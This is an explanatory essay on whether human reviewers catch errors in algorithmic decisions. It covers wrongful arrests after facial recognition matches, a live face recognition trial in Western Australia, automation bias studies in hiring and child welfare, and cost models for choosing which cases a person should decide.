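| How police found the suspect | Witness picks him if he is guilty | Witness picks him if he is innocent | Chance that he is guilty, once picked |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tip unrelated to his appearance | 60% | 10% | 23% |
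| A face search | 60% | 50% | 6% |

In the first row, the witness's choice multiplies the odds of guilt by six (60 ÷ 10), and in the second by only 1.2 (60 ÷ 50). The witness is equally good at recognising a guilty suspect in both rows and may be equally confident. A detective who reads "the victim identified him" in the file cannot tell which row applies without knowing how the photograph got into the line-up.

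The line-up isn't an independent check, because the software's choice of suspect shaped what the witness was shown. It can still help if the witness remembers something the camera missed, such as a scar or a way of standing. An officer who compares the two photographs by eye isn't an independent check either. EU law will require a second officer for some biometric identifications, but that officer will be judging the same resemblance as the first.

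Better software may not solve this problem. Gary Wells, a psychologist at Iowa State University who studies mistaken eyewitnesses, says in Biometric Update's *Problem with police use of facial recognition isn't with the biometrics* that a good algorithm is very likely to find people who look a lot like the suspect. Victims who see their pictures are then very likely, he says, to pick one, even if it's the wrong person. If the offender isn't in the gallery, a more accurate search will tend to find a closer lookalike.

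### Jalil Richardson and Angela Lipps

In April 2025 a man in Jacksonville, Florida, bought a car from someone he had met in a grocery store car park, then learned it was stolen. Investigators from the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office ran surveillance footage of the seller through face recognition software, which listed Jalil Richardson as an 85% match. Richardson lived 400 miles away in Charlotte, North Carolina, and time cards showed he was at work when the seller was in Jacksonville.

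The investigators showed a photo line-up to the witness and his brother, and Reason found no other investigative step besides the face search. The two men's responses were not independent checks, because the software had already chosen Richardson for his resemblance to the seller. Police in North Carolina held Richardson for 33 days, then Florida extradited him and held him for another 53, a total of 86 days. Prosecutors eventually dropped the charges, but Richardson says that he had already lost his job, his house and custody of two of his children because of the arrest and detention.

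The sheriff's office replied that face recognition is one tool among many and that it is "incorrect to assume" it was the deciding factor. Sheriff T.K. Waters had set a stricter standard in 2025, when he answered questions about Dillon's case, in which one of his investigators had run the search. He said he would probably throw out of his office anyone who brought him a face recognition hit as probable cause, and that there had better be "a lot more" to go with it. If the line-up was all his investigators had in Richardson's case, they did not meet that standard.

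Angela Lipps, a 50-year-old grandmother from Tennessee, spent longer in jail. Police in Fargo, North Dakota, were looking for a woman who had used a fake military ID to withdraw large sums from a bank. Biometric Update's *US woman jailed 5 months after facial recognition mismatch, lax police work* reports that face recognition software linked the surveillance video to Lipps. The officer in charge then appears to have only compared the suspect with Lipps's driving licence photograph and social media accounts, which meant checking the same resemblance again. US Marshals arrested her at gunpoint, and she waited in a Tennessee jail as a fugitive from North Dakota, where she said she had never been.

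Reports differ on how long she was in custody, and Biometric Update's article gives four, five and six months in different places. The four months probably covers only her time in Tennessee, while the five or six months also includes the Cass County Jail in Fargo, where she was held until Christmas Eve. Her lawyer secured her release by asking for her bank records, which showed her buying cigarettes in Tennessee while the fraud took place in Fargo. By the time she got home, she had unpaid bills, and because of them she lost her house, her car and her dog.

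Fargo's police chief, David Zibolski, said reporting on the case had gaps, and that his department doesn't own face recognition software but can use federal systems. He also said prosecutors had found enough probable cause to charge the woman. That isn't reassuring, because the prosecutors relied on a file the police had sent them rather than gathering their own evidence. The court dismissed the case without prejudice, so prosecutors could bring the charges again, and Zibolski said the investigation would continue. Fargo now faces a lawsuit over an arrest linked to a face match.

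Several institutions handled each case, and any of them could have asked where the suspect was on the day of the crime. Instead, they relied on the first investigator's conclusion, so none of them caught the wrong match. This is a common-cause failure, as when a second server fails because it runs the same faulty software as the first.

### How many people this has happened to

By the ACLU's latest published count, from June 2026, police in the United States have wrongfully arrested at least 15 people since 2019 after relying on a wrong face match, up from 14 in April. Another Jacksonville case became public in September, when *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom* (Payne, 2026) told the story of a 38-year-old man whom Payne calls Nick.

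This number is a count of only the cases that became public, not a rate. The ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* describes the ten states it lists as those where police are "publicly known" to have made such arrests. Someone whose arrest papers don't mention a face search may never learn that there was one. Calculating a rate would also require the number of arrests that followed a match, which nobody publishes for the whole country. American police had made 2 million searches with Clearview AI, a single supplier, by mid-2024, but the number of searches can't be used instead because most presumably don't lead to an arrest.

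The best evidence on police practice comes from a Washington Post investigation, summarised by Biometric Update. The Post's reporters identified 75 departments that used face recognition and got records from 40 of them on cases in which it led to arrests. Records from 17 departments lacked enough detail to show whether officers had looked for corroboration. Of the other 23 departments, 15 had arrested people with no independent evidence connecting them to the crime. This proportion may not be typical, because the departments had agreed to share their records, and some of the people arrested were probably guilty. But it suggests that the practice of arresting someone on a match alone extends beyond a few careless detectives.

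### Live recognition and the wrong denominator

Live recognition works in the other direction. In 2026, police in Western Australia ran a five-month trial with cameras on or near marked vans. The software compared each passer-by's face with a watchlist that included people with outstanding warrants, missing persons and suspects in serious offences. Western Australia Police Force's *Live Facial Recognition Technology* explains that the software raised an alert only when the similarity score passed a threshold police had set in advance. Officers then looked at the alert and could speak to the person. Under the force's rules, an alert alone is not grounds for arrest.

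An officer on the street can often settle whether a face match is right by asking the person for identification. An identity document is an independent check because it comes from outside the software. It would not have helped Richardson or Lipps, because nobody doubted who they were, and an identity document cannot show whether someone committed a crime.

The trial also shows how much an error rate depends on its denominator. The figures for the first three months come from Qazinform's *Facial recognition trial leads to 79 arrests in Western Australia*, and those for the whole trial come from the police's page. The shares of alerts are calculated from these figures.

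| | First three months | Whole trial |
|---|---|---|
| Faces scanned | 905,117 | 1,380,882 |
| Alerts | 209 | 292 |
| Wrong alerts | 8 | 9 |
| Wrong alerts as a share of faces scanned | 0.0009% | 0.00065% |
| Wrong alerts as a share of alerts | 3.8% | 3.1% |
| Arrests | 79 | 122 |

The police publicised wrong alerts as a share of all faces scanned, which was 0.00065%, or about 1 in 153,000. That is the chance of a wrong alert for someone about to walk past the van. It is of little use for judging whether officers have stopped the right person, because the software has already picked that person out. The relevant figure then is the share of alerts that were wrong, which was about 1 in 32 over the whole trial. An officer who has 0.00065% in mind will think a mistake almost impossible, when he or she should expect one in every few dozen stops.

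The share of wrong alerts also depends on how many people in the crowd are wanted. At the Perth Royal Show, the cameras scanned 223,749 faces and produced 15 alerts, about one for every 15,000 faces, compared with one for every 4,700 over the whole trial. If wrong alerts were as common per face at the show as elsewhere, we would expect one or two of the 15 to be wrong, or about 10%. Alerts from the same software at the same threshold are therefore less reliable in a crowd with a smaller share of wanted people.

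Police Commissioner Col Blanch said that officers arrested none of the nine wrongly flagged people and that each case ended in a conversation, according to Infobae's *Australia Occidental arrestó a 122 personas tras 5 meses de pruebas* (2026). Bill Rowlings of Civil Liberties Australia rejects the police's figure, arguing that nobody will know the error rate until the 122 people arrested have been to court, and that it would be 50% if half of them were not convicted. But a court can acquit someone the software identified correctly, so court outcomes don't measure the software's error rate. Sarah Schwartz of the Human Rights Law Centre asks whether scanning more than a million people is proportionate in a democracy at all, which can't be determined from accuracy figures.

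### What police gain

Police report benefits from live facial recognition. In Western Australia, officers found a woman whose warrant had been outstanding for 426 days and a 78-year-old man who had failed to appear in court over child sex offences. They also identified 146 registered sex offenders and located ten people to check on their welfare. The British government says the technology helped London's Metropolitan Police find people in cases associated with 962 arrests in the year to September 2025, according to Eurasia Review's *A Face Match Is Not An Arrest Warrant*.

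Errors were rare in Britain too. Biometric Update's *Essex Police reveal impressive accuracy of LFR from Corsight, Digital Barriers* reports one wrong alert among 61, from more than 383,000 match attempts. Manx Radio's *Met Police touts success of live facial recognition trial* reports that more than 470,000 people walked past the cameras in a London trial, and that officers spoke to one person because of a false alert, then let them go. The Metropolitan Police also say that crime in the area fell by 10.5% during the trial. This is weaker evidence of a benefit than the arrests, because crime can fall for many reasons and the figure alone doesn't show whether it also fell in similar areas.

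None of these figures measures the accuracy of retrospective searches. Essex Police compared passers-by with watchlists of 1,322 people in total. A search in Florida covers tens of millions of photographs and may start from a picture of a screen. Katie Kinsey of the Policing Project at New York University told the Washington Post that the software performs nearly perfectly in laboratory tests with clear photographs. She said nobody has independently tested it the way police typically use it, with poor images and an officer choosing from a list.

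### What courts and police rules require

In August 2024 a man tried to cash a suspicious cheque with a false driving licence at a bank in Florence, Kentucky. Detective Ryan Kilmer ran a still from the bank's camera through face recognition software, which returned a mug shot of Alain Vizcay Osorio and a Facebook profile in another name. Diario Judicial's *Que el algoritmo no te mande en cana* gives the fullest account of what followed. Kilmer swore in his criminal complaint that he had found the photograph using "investigative tools" and that it matched the video. Police arrested Osorio on 9 January 2025, and he stayed in custody until he got bail on 24 January. A grand jury indicted him in March. Prosecutors dropped the case in May, after Osorio showed he had been working in Nebraska when the man was at the bank.

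Osorio sued Kilmer, who denies wrongdoing and asked the court to end the case on the written pleadings. Judge S. Chad Meredith refused in November 2026. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports his ruling that the US Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". Kilmer had relied on an earlier case about an officer who didn't verify information from an FBI file, but the judge said that failing to check the FBI's work is different from doing nothing to corroborate an AI system. He compared unquestioning trust in the software to consulting a Magic 8 Ball, a toy that gives random answers, though he accepted that the software is probably more reliable.

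The ruling lets the lawsuit continue but does not decide whether Kilmer is liable. At this stage the judge had to treat Osorio's allegations as true. He also refused Kilmer qualified immunity, which protects officials from paying damages unless they violated a clearly established right. Kilmer may still receive it later if the evidence differs from the allegations.

Another federal judge had ruled for the police in a case involving a line-up. Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff for a carjacking in February 2023, when she was eight months pregnant. Face recognition had linked her to video from a petrol station, and the victim then picked her photograph from a line-up. White reports in *Woman wrongly accused of carjacking loses lawsuit against Detroit police* that Judge Judith Levy called the arrest troubling but dismissed the suit in August 2025, because Woodruff's lawyer had not shown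 that the officer lacked probable cause. The lawyer said he would appeal. The two cases differ in other ways, including Osorio's claim that the detective misled the court. But an officer who reads them together might conclude that a match is sufficient once a witness confirms it, even though the witness may add very little evidence.

A 2024 settlement limits how Detroit police can use face matches. It resolved a case brought by Robert Williams, whom they had wrongly arrested for shoplifting in 2020 after what their chief called "clearly sloppy, sloppy investigative work", as quoted in the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2024). According to Eurasia Review, detectives may not hold a line-up on the basis of a face match alone, or seek an arrest warrant based only on the match and the resulting line-up. They must document reliable evidence from an independent source, and a supervisor must review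 the case.

The last two requirements matter because a general warning is easy to ignore. Florence's police policy already treated face recognition matches as leads that could not establish probable cause without further investigation, and a model policy from the Kentucky League of Cities (2025) has a similar rule. Neither a warning nor such a policy forces anyone to look at the evidence before an arrest. Detroit's rules at least give a supervisor something specific to ask for, though the settlement's terms don't show how often supervisors refuse.

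### What remains without the match

Eurasia Review proposes asking what reliable evidence would still connect a person to the crime if the software's suggestion were removed from the case file. A line-up must also be removed if the person was in it only because of the match, and so must an officer's comparison of the photographs. According to the published accounts, nothing would then have remained against Richardson, Lipps or Osorio. A man wanted on a warrant in Perth is in a different position, because the warrant existed before the camera captured his face and officers need only confirm who he is.

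The test should allow some evidence that police find by following up a match, or the software would be useless even for leads. Suppose a search suggests a name, and the restaurant's payment records then show that this person paid for the suspect's order. Although the match led police to the payment record, the record counts as independent evidence because it would identify the same person whatever he looked like. Police can often get such records without arresting anyone, and the records are just as useful for clearing a suspect, as Lipps's bank records were.

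Some critics think no rule about evidence is enough. Adam Schwartz of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told a Jacksonville television station that the technology is too dangerous for police to use at all. The Washington Post's findings partly support this view, because 15 departments had made arrests without the corroboration that police policies commonly require. But a complete ban would also end the live searches that find people with outstanding warrants, where an officer can check the alert on the spot. The case for restriction is strongest for retrospective searches, at least in departments that cannot show what evidence besides the match they had before each arrest.

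## Whether human reviewers catch the machine's errors

Before each of the arrests in Jacksonville, Fargo and Florence, a police officer looked at the software's suggestion and accepted it. Employers also rely on people to catch hiring software's mistakes. The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) cites a survey in which 80% of organisations using AI hiring tools said they don't reject applicants without human review. How much human review protects applicants depends on how often reviewers notice wrong outputs and how often they overrule correct ones.

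Much of the early research on this problem came from aviation. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had volunteers monitor gauges in a simulated flight task. Some of them had a computer that prompted them when something needed attention and recommended what to do. The computer was very reliable, but only the gauges were always right. Volunteers with the computer monitored less well than those without it. They made errors of omission, missing events when the computer failed to prompt them, and errors of commission, following a wrong recommendation even when it contradicted the gauges and their training. Similarly, a recruiter who never opens the red files risks an error of omission, and a detective who arrests someone on a wrong match has made an error of commission.

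### How good a reviewer has to be

A reviewer can make decisions worse as well as better. Suppose a decision has two possible outcomes and the software gets a share a of cases right. The reviewer corrects a share f of its errors but also spoils a share s of its correct outputs. The final accuracy is then

a + (1 − a)f − as.

The reviewer improves on the software only if f/s is greater than a/(1 − a), where f is the chance that the reviewer overrules a wrong output, s is the chance that they overrule a correct one, and a is the software's accuracy. If the software is right 75% of the time, the reviewer must be more than three times as likely to overrule a wrong output as a correct one. The ratio must exceed 19 at 95% accuracy and 99 at 99% accuracy, because there are fewer errors to correct and more correct outputs to overrule by mistake.

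This makes override rates even harder to interpret, since the same rate could reflect mostly corrections or mostly new mistakes. The formula also treats all errors as equally bad. If one kind is much worse, such as jailing an innocent person, a reviewer who prevents such errors may be worth having even if they also block many correct matches.

### Why reviewers miss errors

One cause is anchoring. People who see a number before making their own estimate tend to stay too close to it, so an officer who has read "93%" may see more resemblance between two photographs than one who hasn't. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025) report in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* that people rely more on a recommendation if they see it before forming their own view.

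Attention also falls when errors are rare. If a hiring tool is wrong about one applicant in 100, a recruiter who checks 50 files a day will see an error about once every two days. Htin, in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, calls the resulting loss of alertness "vigilance decrement" and cites the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The car's software failed to classify the pedestrian correctly, and the safety driver was streaming a television show.

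Reviewers may also be short of time. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, cite research showing that time pressure and complex tasks can both increase reliance on software. But extra time does little to help a reviewer who has no independent information, such as a detective with only two photographs to compare.

Reviewers can face consequences for disagreeing with the software. A recruiter who rejects the tool's top-ranked candidate may have to explain why, while one who agrees with the tool usually doesn't. Htin points out that social workers can be blamed for ignoring the data if they override the software and a tragedy follows, or for enforcing its bias if they follow it and it discriminates. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite evidence that social accountability reduces automation bias, but this presumably depends on what reviewers have to account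 for, since agreeing is easiest when they must justify only their disagreements.

Reviewers can also rely on software too little. After seeing an algorithm make mistakes, people tend to disregard it even when it is more accurate than their own judgement, which researchers call algorithm aversion. In the formula, automation bias lowers f and algorithm aversion raises s.

### Screening résumés with a biased AI

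In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues tested whether people correct racial bias in an AI's hiring recommendations. They analysed 1,526 hiring decisions for 16 occupations, made by 528 online participants in the United States. In each round, a participant had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three people to interview. Two candidates were white men and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic men, all equally qualified. The fifth was unqualified and was included to hide the study's purpose. Anyone who didn't choose him had to choose two candidates from one group and one from the other.

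The AI was simulated, so the researchers could control how biased it was. Its "moderate" bias matched the average preference for white candidates that they had measured in three real language models, or reversed it. Its "severe" bias recommended candidates from only one group. These are the results for high-status jobs such as nurse practitioner and construction manager:

| AI's recommendations | How often the AI favoured white candidates | How often participants did |
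|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias towards white candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Severe bias towards white candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderate bias towards non-white candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Severe bias towards non-white candidates | 0% | 9% |

When the AI was moderately biased, participants followed it so closely that the researchers found no significant difference between the participants' preferences and the AI's. Participants resisted severe bias only slightly. Even those who rated the recommendations as poor shifted towards them in some conditions. "Unless bias is obvious, people were perfectly willing to accept the AI's biases," Kyra Wilson, the lead author, told the University of Washington.

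The four main candidates in the experiment were equally qualified, so following the AI never meant choosing a worse one, and using its advice to break a tie is reasonable in any single round. The bias appears only across many rounds, which a reviewer with one vacancy never sees. The AI also never recommended the unqualified candidate, so the experiment can't show whether participants would have caught a blatant mistake. The result is limited but still serious, because employers often present human review as a protection against discrimination.

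The participants were paid $8.65 for about 25 minutes' work and had no stake in whom they chose. Professional recruiters might take more care, though participants' hiring experience made no clear difference in an exploratory analysis. Taking a test of unconscious racial associations beforehand appeared to shift choices about 13% away from stereotypes, but no individual comparison was statistically significant.

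### Does better AI make recruiters careless?

For *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 applications each for a software engineering job, judging the applicants on mathematical ability alone. The applications came from an international survey that had tested people's skills, so he could check each judgement against a real score. He randomly assigned each recruiter no AI, a weaker AI, a better AI or a perfect one, and told those with an AI how good it was.

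He expected better AI to make recruiters less careful, and he built a mathematical model to explain why. In the model, a recruiter can either follow the AI or check the application, which takes effort but always leads to the right answer. Suppose the effort offsets a fifth of the value of a correct decision, so checking is worthwhile only when the AI has more than a 20% chance of being wrong. If that chance is 25%, the recruiter checks and gets every case right. If it is 15%, the recruiter follows the AI, and accuracy falls to 85%.

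The experiment seemed to confirm this. Recruiters with the better AI spent less time on the applications, followed its recommendations more automatically and were less accurate than those with the weaker AI, who also improved as they went along. Dell'Acqua concludes that getting the best results from people and AI together may require lower-quality AI.

But Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, draws the opposite lesson from the same experiment. He calculated these accuracy figures from his own reading of Dell'Acqua's results:

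| | AI alone | Recruiters |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 72.3% |
| Weaker AI | 75% | 75.4% |
| Better AI | 85% | 74.4% |

Recruiters who accepted every recommendation from the better AI would have judged 850 of every 1,000 applications correctly, but the recruiters using it judged only 744 correctly. They must have overruled at least 106 more correct recommendations than wrong ones. Recruiters with the weaker AI judged about four more per 1,000 correctly than that AI would have alone. Those with the better AI seem to have paid too little attention to judge the applications well, while still overruling it often enough to do harm.

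Collins's figures also undermine the model's assumption that effort leads to the right answer, which Dell'Acqua describes as a simplification. Recruiters working without AI were right only 72.3% of the time, less often than either tool. A weaker AI may keep reviewers alert, but this helps only if alert reviewers know something the AI doesn't. These recruiters had to estimate maths scores from applications and could not interview anyone.

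Collins doubts that the difference between the two groups would appear in a repeat experiment. It is only one percentage point on his figures, and even on the measure where it was clearest, the statistical evidence was borderline. The groups' instructions also differed in several ways at once. One group read that its AI performed "very well" and made "a few" mistakes, and the other that its AI performed "well" and made "some". He finds the effects on time and effort more believable. His comparison with the AI alone doesn't depend on any difference between the groups, since neither did noticeably better than the weaker AI by itself.

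Dell'Acqua reports that experienced recruiters accounted for the results. They benefited from the weaker AI. When the AI was very good, they did worse than inexperienced recruiters because they were more inclined to rely on their own judgement.

### Gender balance at a Danish recruitment agency

The best recent evidence from real recruitment is more favourable to human involvement. In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, Kaya and Bogers (2026) analysed 58,765 vacancies that recruiters at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, handled between April 2023 and July 2025. For each vacancy, software recommended 100 people from a database of CVs. The recruiter could look at or skip these recommendations, then search the database by hand and contact suitable people, usually 15 to 25. Recruiters could not see candidates' names, photographs or gender.

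Kaya and Bogers divided women's selection rate by men's, much as in the four-fifths rule, so a ratio below 1 means women were under-represented.

| Who chose the candidates | Ratio of women's selection rate to men's |
|---|---|
| Software alone (its top recommendations) | 0.699 |
| Recruiters who skipped the recommendations | 0.813 |
| Recruiters who looked at the recommendations | 0.854 |

The recruiters in the last row improved the gender balance in two steps. The people they contacted from the software's list had a ratio of 0.791, which was better than the list's, and the people they later found by hand had a ratio of 0.876. Recruiters may have noticed that the list contained few women and compensated, but they couldn't see gender directly, and Kaya and Bogers could not establish what caused the improvement.

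The advantage of combining recruiters and software may not be real, because recruiters chose when to use the recommendations. They often based that choice on a job's difficulty or industry, so the jobs where they used the recommendations differ from the jobs where they didn't. The software's own top recommendations had a ratio of 0.710 for jobs where recruiters looked at them and 0.699 across all jobs, which implies about 0.68 for jobs where recruiters skipped them. That gap of 0.03 existed before any recruiter had acted, and it accounts for most of the 0.041 gap between recruiters who used the recommendations and those who didn't. The recruiters' improvement on the software's list is better established, because they were choosing from that list.

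The measure compares men and women in the whole database, not just those qualified for each job, so a ratio below 1 doesn't prove discrimination. It also doesn't show whether the people contacted were good candidates, and Jobindex, where Kaya works, doesn't know whom the employers hired.

These results don't necessarily contradict those of Wilson and colleagues, because the Danish recruiters could search beyond the AI's list, while Wilson's participants had to choose from five résumés in four minutes. The Danish software was also an older kind that matches CVs to job advertisements, so the study doesn't show how recruiters would treat a chatbot's confident explanation of its choice.

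### When call screeners overrode the wrong score

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, provided a rare test of reviewers in a job with serious consequences. Staff on the county's child-welfare hotline decide which reports of neglect or abuse to investigate. Since August 2016, software has used public records to give each case a risk score from 1 to 20. It labels the highest-risk cases "mandatory", and workers need a supervisor's approval to skip the investigation.

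The county later discovered that some of the scores were wrong because database queries had been returning zeros for parts of a family's history. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones workers had seen, using 11,802 reports from before and after the software's introduction. Most of the errors were small, but some were large enough to add or remove the mandatory label.

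If workers had followed the software blindly, they would have treated all cases with similar displayed scores alike. They didn't, as the cases with displayed scores between 11 and 15 show:

| Displayed score | Cases investigated | Investigated cases in which the county then offered services |
|---|---|---|
| Too low | almost 60% | more than half |
| Correct or too high | about 30% | 15% |

Workers picked out many of the cases that the software had underrated, and the social workers who visited these families more often found that they needed help. The social workers' findings matter because the recalculated score is only another prediction. Workers recognised cases that should have carried the mandatory label even when the displayed score was more than 12 points too low.

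The reviewers were worse at correcting scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of all cases with a mandatory label and 57% of those labelled by mistake, though some of these may have merited investigation for other reasons. Having to ask a supervisor may have discouraged overrides, as may the fear of wrongly dismissing a report of abuse. Outside the highest scores, the researchers found no comparable correction of overestimates.

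The study was not an experiment, so it can't establish why the workers did so well. De-Arteaga and colleagues think it mattered that the workers could hear the call and look up the family's records themselves. The software's fault was in how it retrieved those records, so a worker who opened the file saw the correct history. The workers had also learned to make these decisions before the software arrived, and newer staff might not do as well.

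The study also shows a limit of checking cases one at a time. Workers compensated for many wrong scores but apparently did not realise the software had a fault. They saw only the final score. The researchers think workers might have noticed the faulty inputs if the screen had displayed them, but displaying them could also have made workers less likely to open the original records.

### Do people and AI together beat the better of the two?

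One explanation for the conflicting results is that many experiments test people without relevant expertise or a stake in the decision. Ziadeh and Knoche found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without it. Five of the nine recruited people from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and asked them to make judgments in which they had no stake, such as whether a criminal would reoffend. All four studies without automation bias used professionals or other experts on tasks from their own field. Studies with similar participants and tasks that did find the bias generally found a weaker effect.

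This comparison covers a few very different studies, so it can only suggest a cause. It fits the results from Allegheny County. But weaker automation bias doesn't guarantee better decisions. The experienced recruiters in Dell'Acqua's study were less inclined to follow the AI, and they lost accuracy when they should have followed it.

*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments. It compared people working with AI against whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. On average, the combination did worse by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). The combination usually did better than people working alone, so an organisation can see its staff improve with AI and still get worse results than the AI would have achieved without them.

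Combinations of people and AI did worse than the better partner on decision tasks, but had significantly better results on tasks that involved creating something, such as text or images. Combining the two also improved results when people alone outperformed the AI, but worsened them when the AI alone was better. The formula for a reviewer would predict this, since someone who is worse than the AI at a task will probably also struggle to tell which of its answers are wrong.

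These averages don't apply to every form of review. A recruiter who phones a former employer, for example, has evidence that most participants in the experiments never had. The pooled experiments also date from before mid-2023, so they didn't test today's models. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (Daish, Dix and colleagues, 2026) still describes people working with AI as generally less accurate than AI alone, but it cites older studies for this. In its own experiment, 48 non-experts made parole decisions with simulated recommendations. None of these studies measures how well professionals catch the errors of the newest language models. If those models are more accurate, reviewers will find it harder to add anything unless they have information the models lack.

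A person can make the decision using evidence the AI has collected, instead of checking a decision the AI has made. In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) randomly assigned 70,000 job applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent or a choice between them. Human recruiters then made every hiring decision, based on the interview and a standardised test. AI-led interviews increased job offers by 12%, which professional recruiters had not expected. The recruiters had no AI decision to defer to, but they still relied on the AI to ask the right questions.

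### The case for leaving the decision to the algorithm

Collins concludes that employers should remove people from simple prediction tasks like the one in Dell'Acqua's experiment. The first reason is that, in decades of research, statistical models have predicted better than experts on many tasks. When a model is better, a reviewer's overrides tend to make the final decisions less accurate.

Overrides can also be unfair. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a study of bail decisions in Kentucky, where judges overrode low and moderate risk ratings more often for Black defendants than for white ones, which contributed to a wider racial gap in detention. An organisation can test an algorithm on thousands of cases and correct it everywhere at once, which is much harder with hundreds of judges. The experiment by Wilson and colleagues partly supports correcting the software, since participants treated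 the groups equally when the AI did. Removing bias from the software would probably have achieved more than telling reviewers to watch for it.

A nominal reviewer can also hide who is responsible. Htin uses the term "liability sponge" for a person who takes the blame for a system they could not realistically control. After the Arizona crash, prosecutors charged the safety driver with negligent homicide, while Uber reached a civil settlement with the victim's family. Without a reviewer to blame, it might be clearer that the organisation that chose the software is responsible for its mistakes.

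This case holds only if the software's accuracy is known and will last. Dell'Acqua had a maths score for every applicant, but employers have no comparable measure for the people they reject. Software that performs well in testing can also fail in use, as it did in Allegheny County. If the county had automated its decisions, nobody would have been there to notice the high-risk children whose scores were too low. Average accuracy also doesn't show which errors remain, and ten unnecessary investigations may be less harmful than one missed case of serious abuse.

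The fairness argument depends on somebody measuring the software's bias and correcting it. At Jobindex, automatically contacting the candidates the software recommended most highly would have left women less well represented than they were under the recruiters, and nobody retrained the software during the 27-month study. Removing the reviewer makes the organisation accountable only if the people affected can find out what happened and challenge it.

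The case is therefore strongest for frequent, similar predictions whose results the organisation can check later, such as estimating test scores. It is much weaker when a person can get decisive evidence that the software lacks, such as the time cards that showed where Jalil Richardson was.

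## How to choose which cases a person must decide

Reviewers have limited time and can make decisions worse, so an organisation has to choose which cases to give them. It can choose by type of decision, for example by letting software invite applicants to an interview but never reject them. It can choose by uncertainty, so that the software settles clear cases and passes doubtful ones to a person. Or it can have people check a random sample. Each method catches mistakes that the others miss, so an organisation may want to use all three.

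### When a review is worth its cost

Suppose the software's output has a probability p of being wrong, and a wrong decision costs C. Accepting the output then has an expected cost of pC. A review costs R in staff time, and the reviewer's decision has a probability h of being wrong, so reviewing has an expected cost of R + hC. Reviewing is cheaper when pC > R + hC, and dividing by C gives

p > h + R/C.

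A case should go to a person only when the software is more likely to be wrong than the reviewer, by a large enough margin to justify the reviewer's time. In *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* (2020), Bansal, Nushi and colleagues derive an equivalent threshold for someone who can either accept a recommendation or solve the problem themselves.

The result depends heavily on whose losses C includes. An employer that rejects a good applicant may lose little, because it has plenty of others, but the applicant may lose a job. These invented figures show the difference:

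| Decision | Cost of review (R) | Cost of a wrong decision (C) | Reviewer's error (h) | Review if p exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejecting an applicant, counting only the employer's loss | $2 | $20 | 10% | 20% |
| The same, counting the applicant's loss too | $2 | $1,000 | 10% | 10.2% |
| Arresting someone after a face match, counting only the police's loss | $200 | $2,000 | 1% | 11% |
| The same, counting the suspect's loss too | $200 | $200,000 | 1% | 1.1% |

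Suppose 5% of face matches are wrong and it costs $200 to have a person check one. A police force will skip the check if it counts only its own loss from a wrong match, but will check every match if it also counts the suspect's loss. However, a larger loss doesn't justify review where the software is wrong less often than the reviewer. If recruiters are wrong 10% of the time, their reviews add mistakes wherever the software's error rate is below 10%.

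Like the formula for a reviewer's effect on accuracy, the rule treats all mistakes as equally bad. In hiring, wrongly overturning a rejection leads to an unnecessary interview, while wrongly upholding one deprives the applicant of a chance of a job. Suppose 5% of rejections are wrong, and the reviewer corrects 90% of those but also overturns 10% of the correct ones. If a wrong rejection costs $1,000 and an unnecessary interview $50, each review prevents $45 of harm on average (5% × 90% × $1,000) and costs $6.75 ($2 of staff time, plus 95% × 10% × $50). Under the simple rule, the employer would have skipped this review, because 5% is below 10.2%. This difference in harm is the best argument for requiring a person before any adverse outcome, even when the software is more accurate overall. But if the employer counts only its own $20 loss from a wrong rejection, the review prevents 90 cents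 of harm.

### A person for every rejection

The average pymetrics position drew 2,404 applications, and the models recommended against 41.8% of them, or about 1,005. Reviewing these at three minutes each would take about 50 hours. Bommasani and colleagues say people cannot feasibly review every application by hand, which would take 120 hours at the same pace. Reviewing only the rejections is possible but expensive, at about $2,000 per position if a recruiter costs $40 an hour. The employers in the data had 11.2 positions on average, so an average employer would need more than 560 hours.

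A recruiter with that much to read will probably speed up. At 31 seconds per file, the median mentioned earlier for recruiters reading résumés, reviewing the 1,005 rejections takes less than nine hours, but the review may be little more than a formality. An employer that can spare only ten hours might do better to spend three minutes on each of 200 applications, provided it can tell which 200 to choose.

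Human review is easier for police because arrests are much rarer than scans. Western Australia's trial scanned nearly 1.4 million faces but led to only 122 arrests in five months, so a force can have someone look for independent evidence before each arrest that depends on a match.

### Passing on the uncertain cases

*Classification with Reject Option* (2025) traces the idea of letting a machine decline to answer to C. K. Chow in 1957. Under Chow's rule, the system answers only when the probability of its most likely answer is high enough. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example in which declining is a fifth as bad as making a mistake. The system should then answer when it is more than 80% sure and otherwise pass the case on. This is the review rule with R/C = 0.2 and a reviewer who never makes a mistake.

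Human reviewers also make mistakes, and some cases are hard for them too. Researchers therefore developed "learning to defer", which takes the reviewer's likely mistakes into account. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020) trains two functions together, a classifier that predicts the answer and a rejector that assigns each case to the classifier or the expert. A case that both would probably get wrong may stay with the classifier, because sending it to a person would take time without improving the result.

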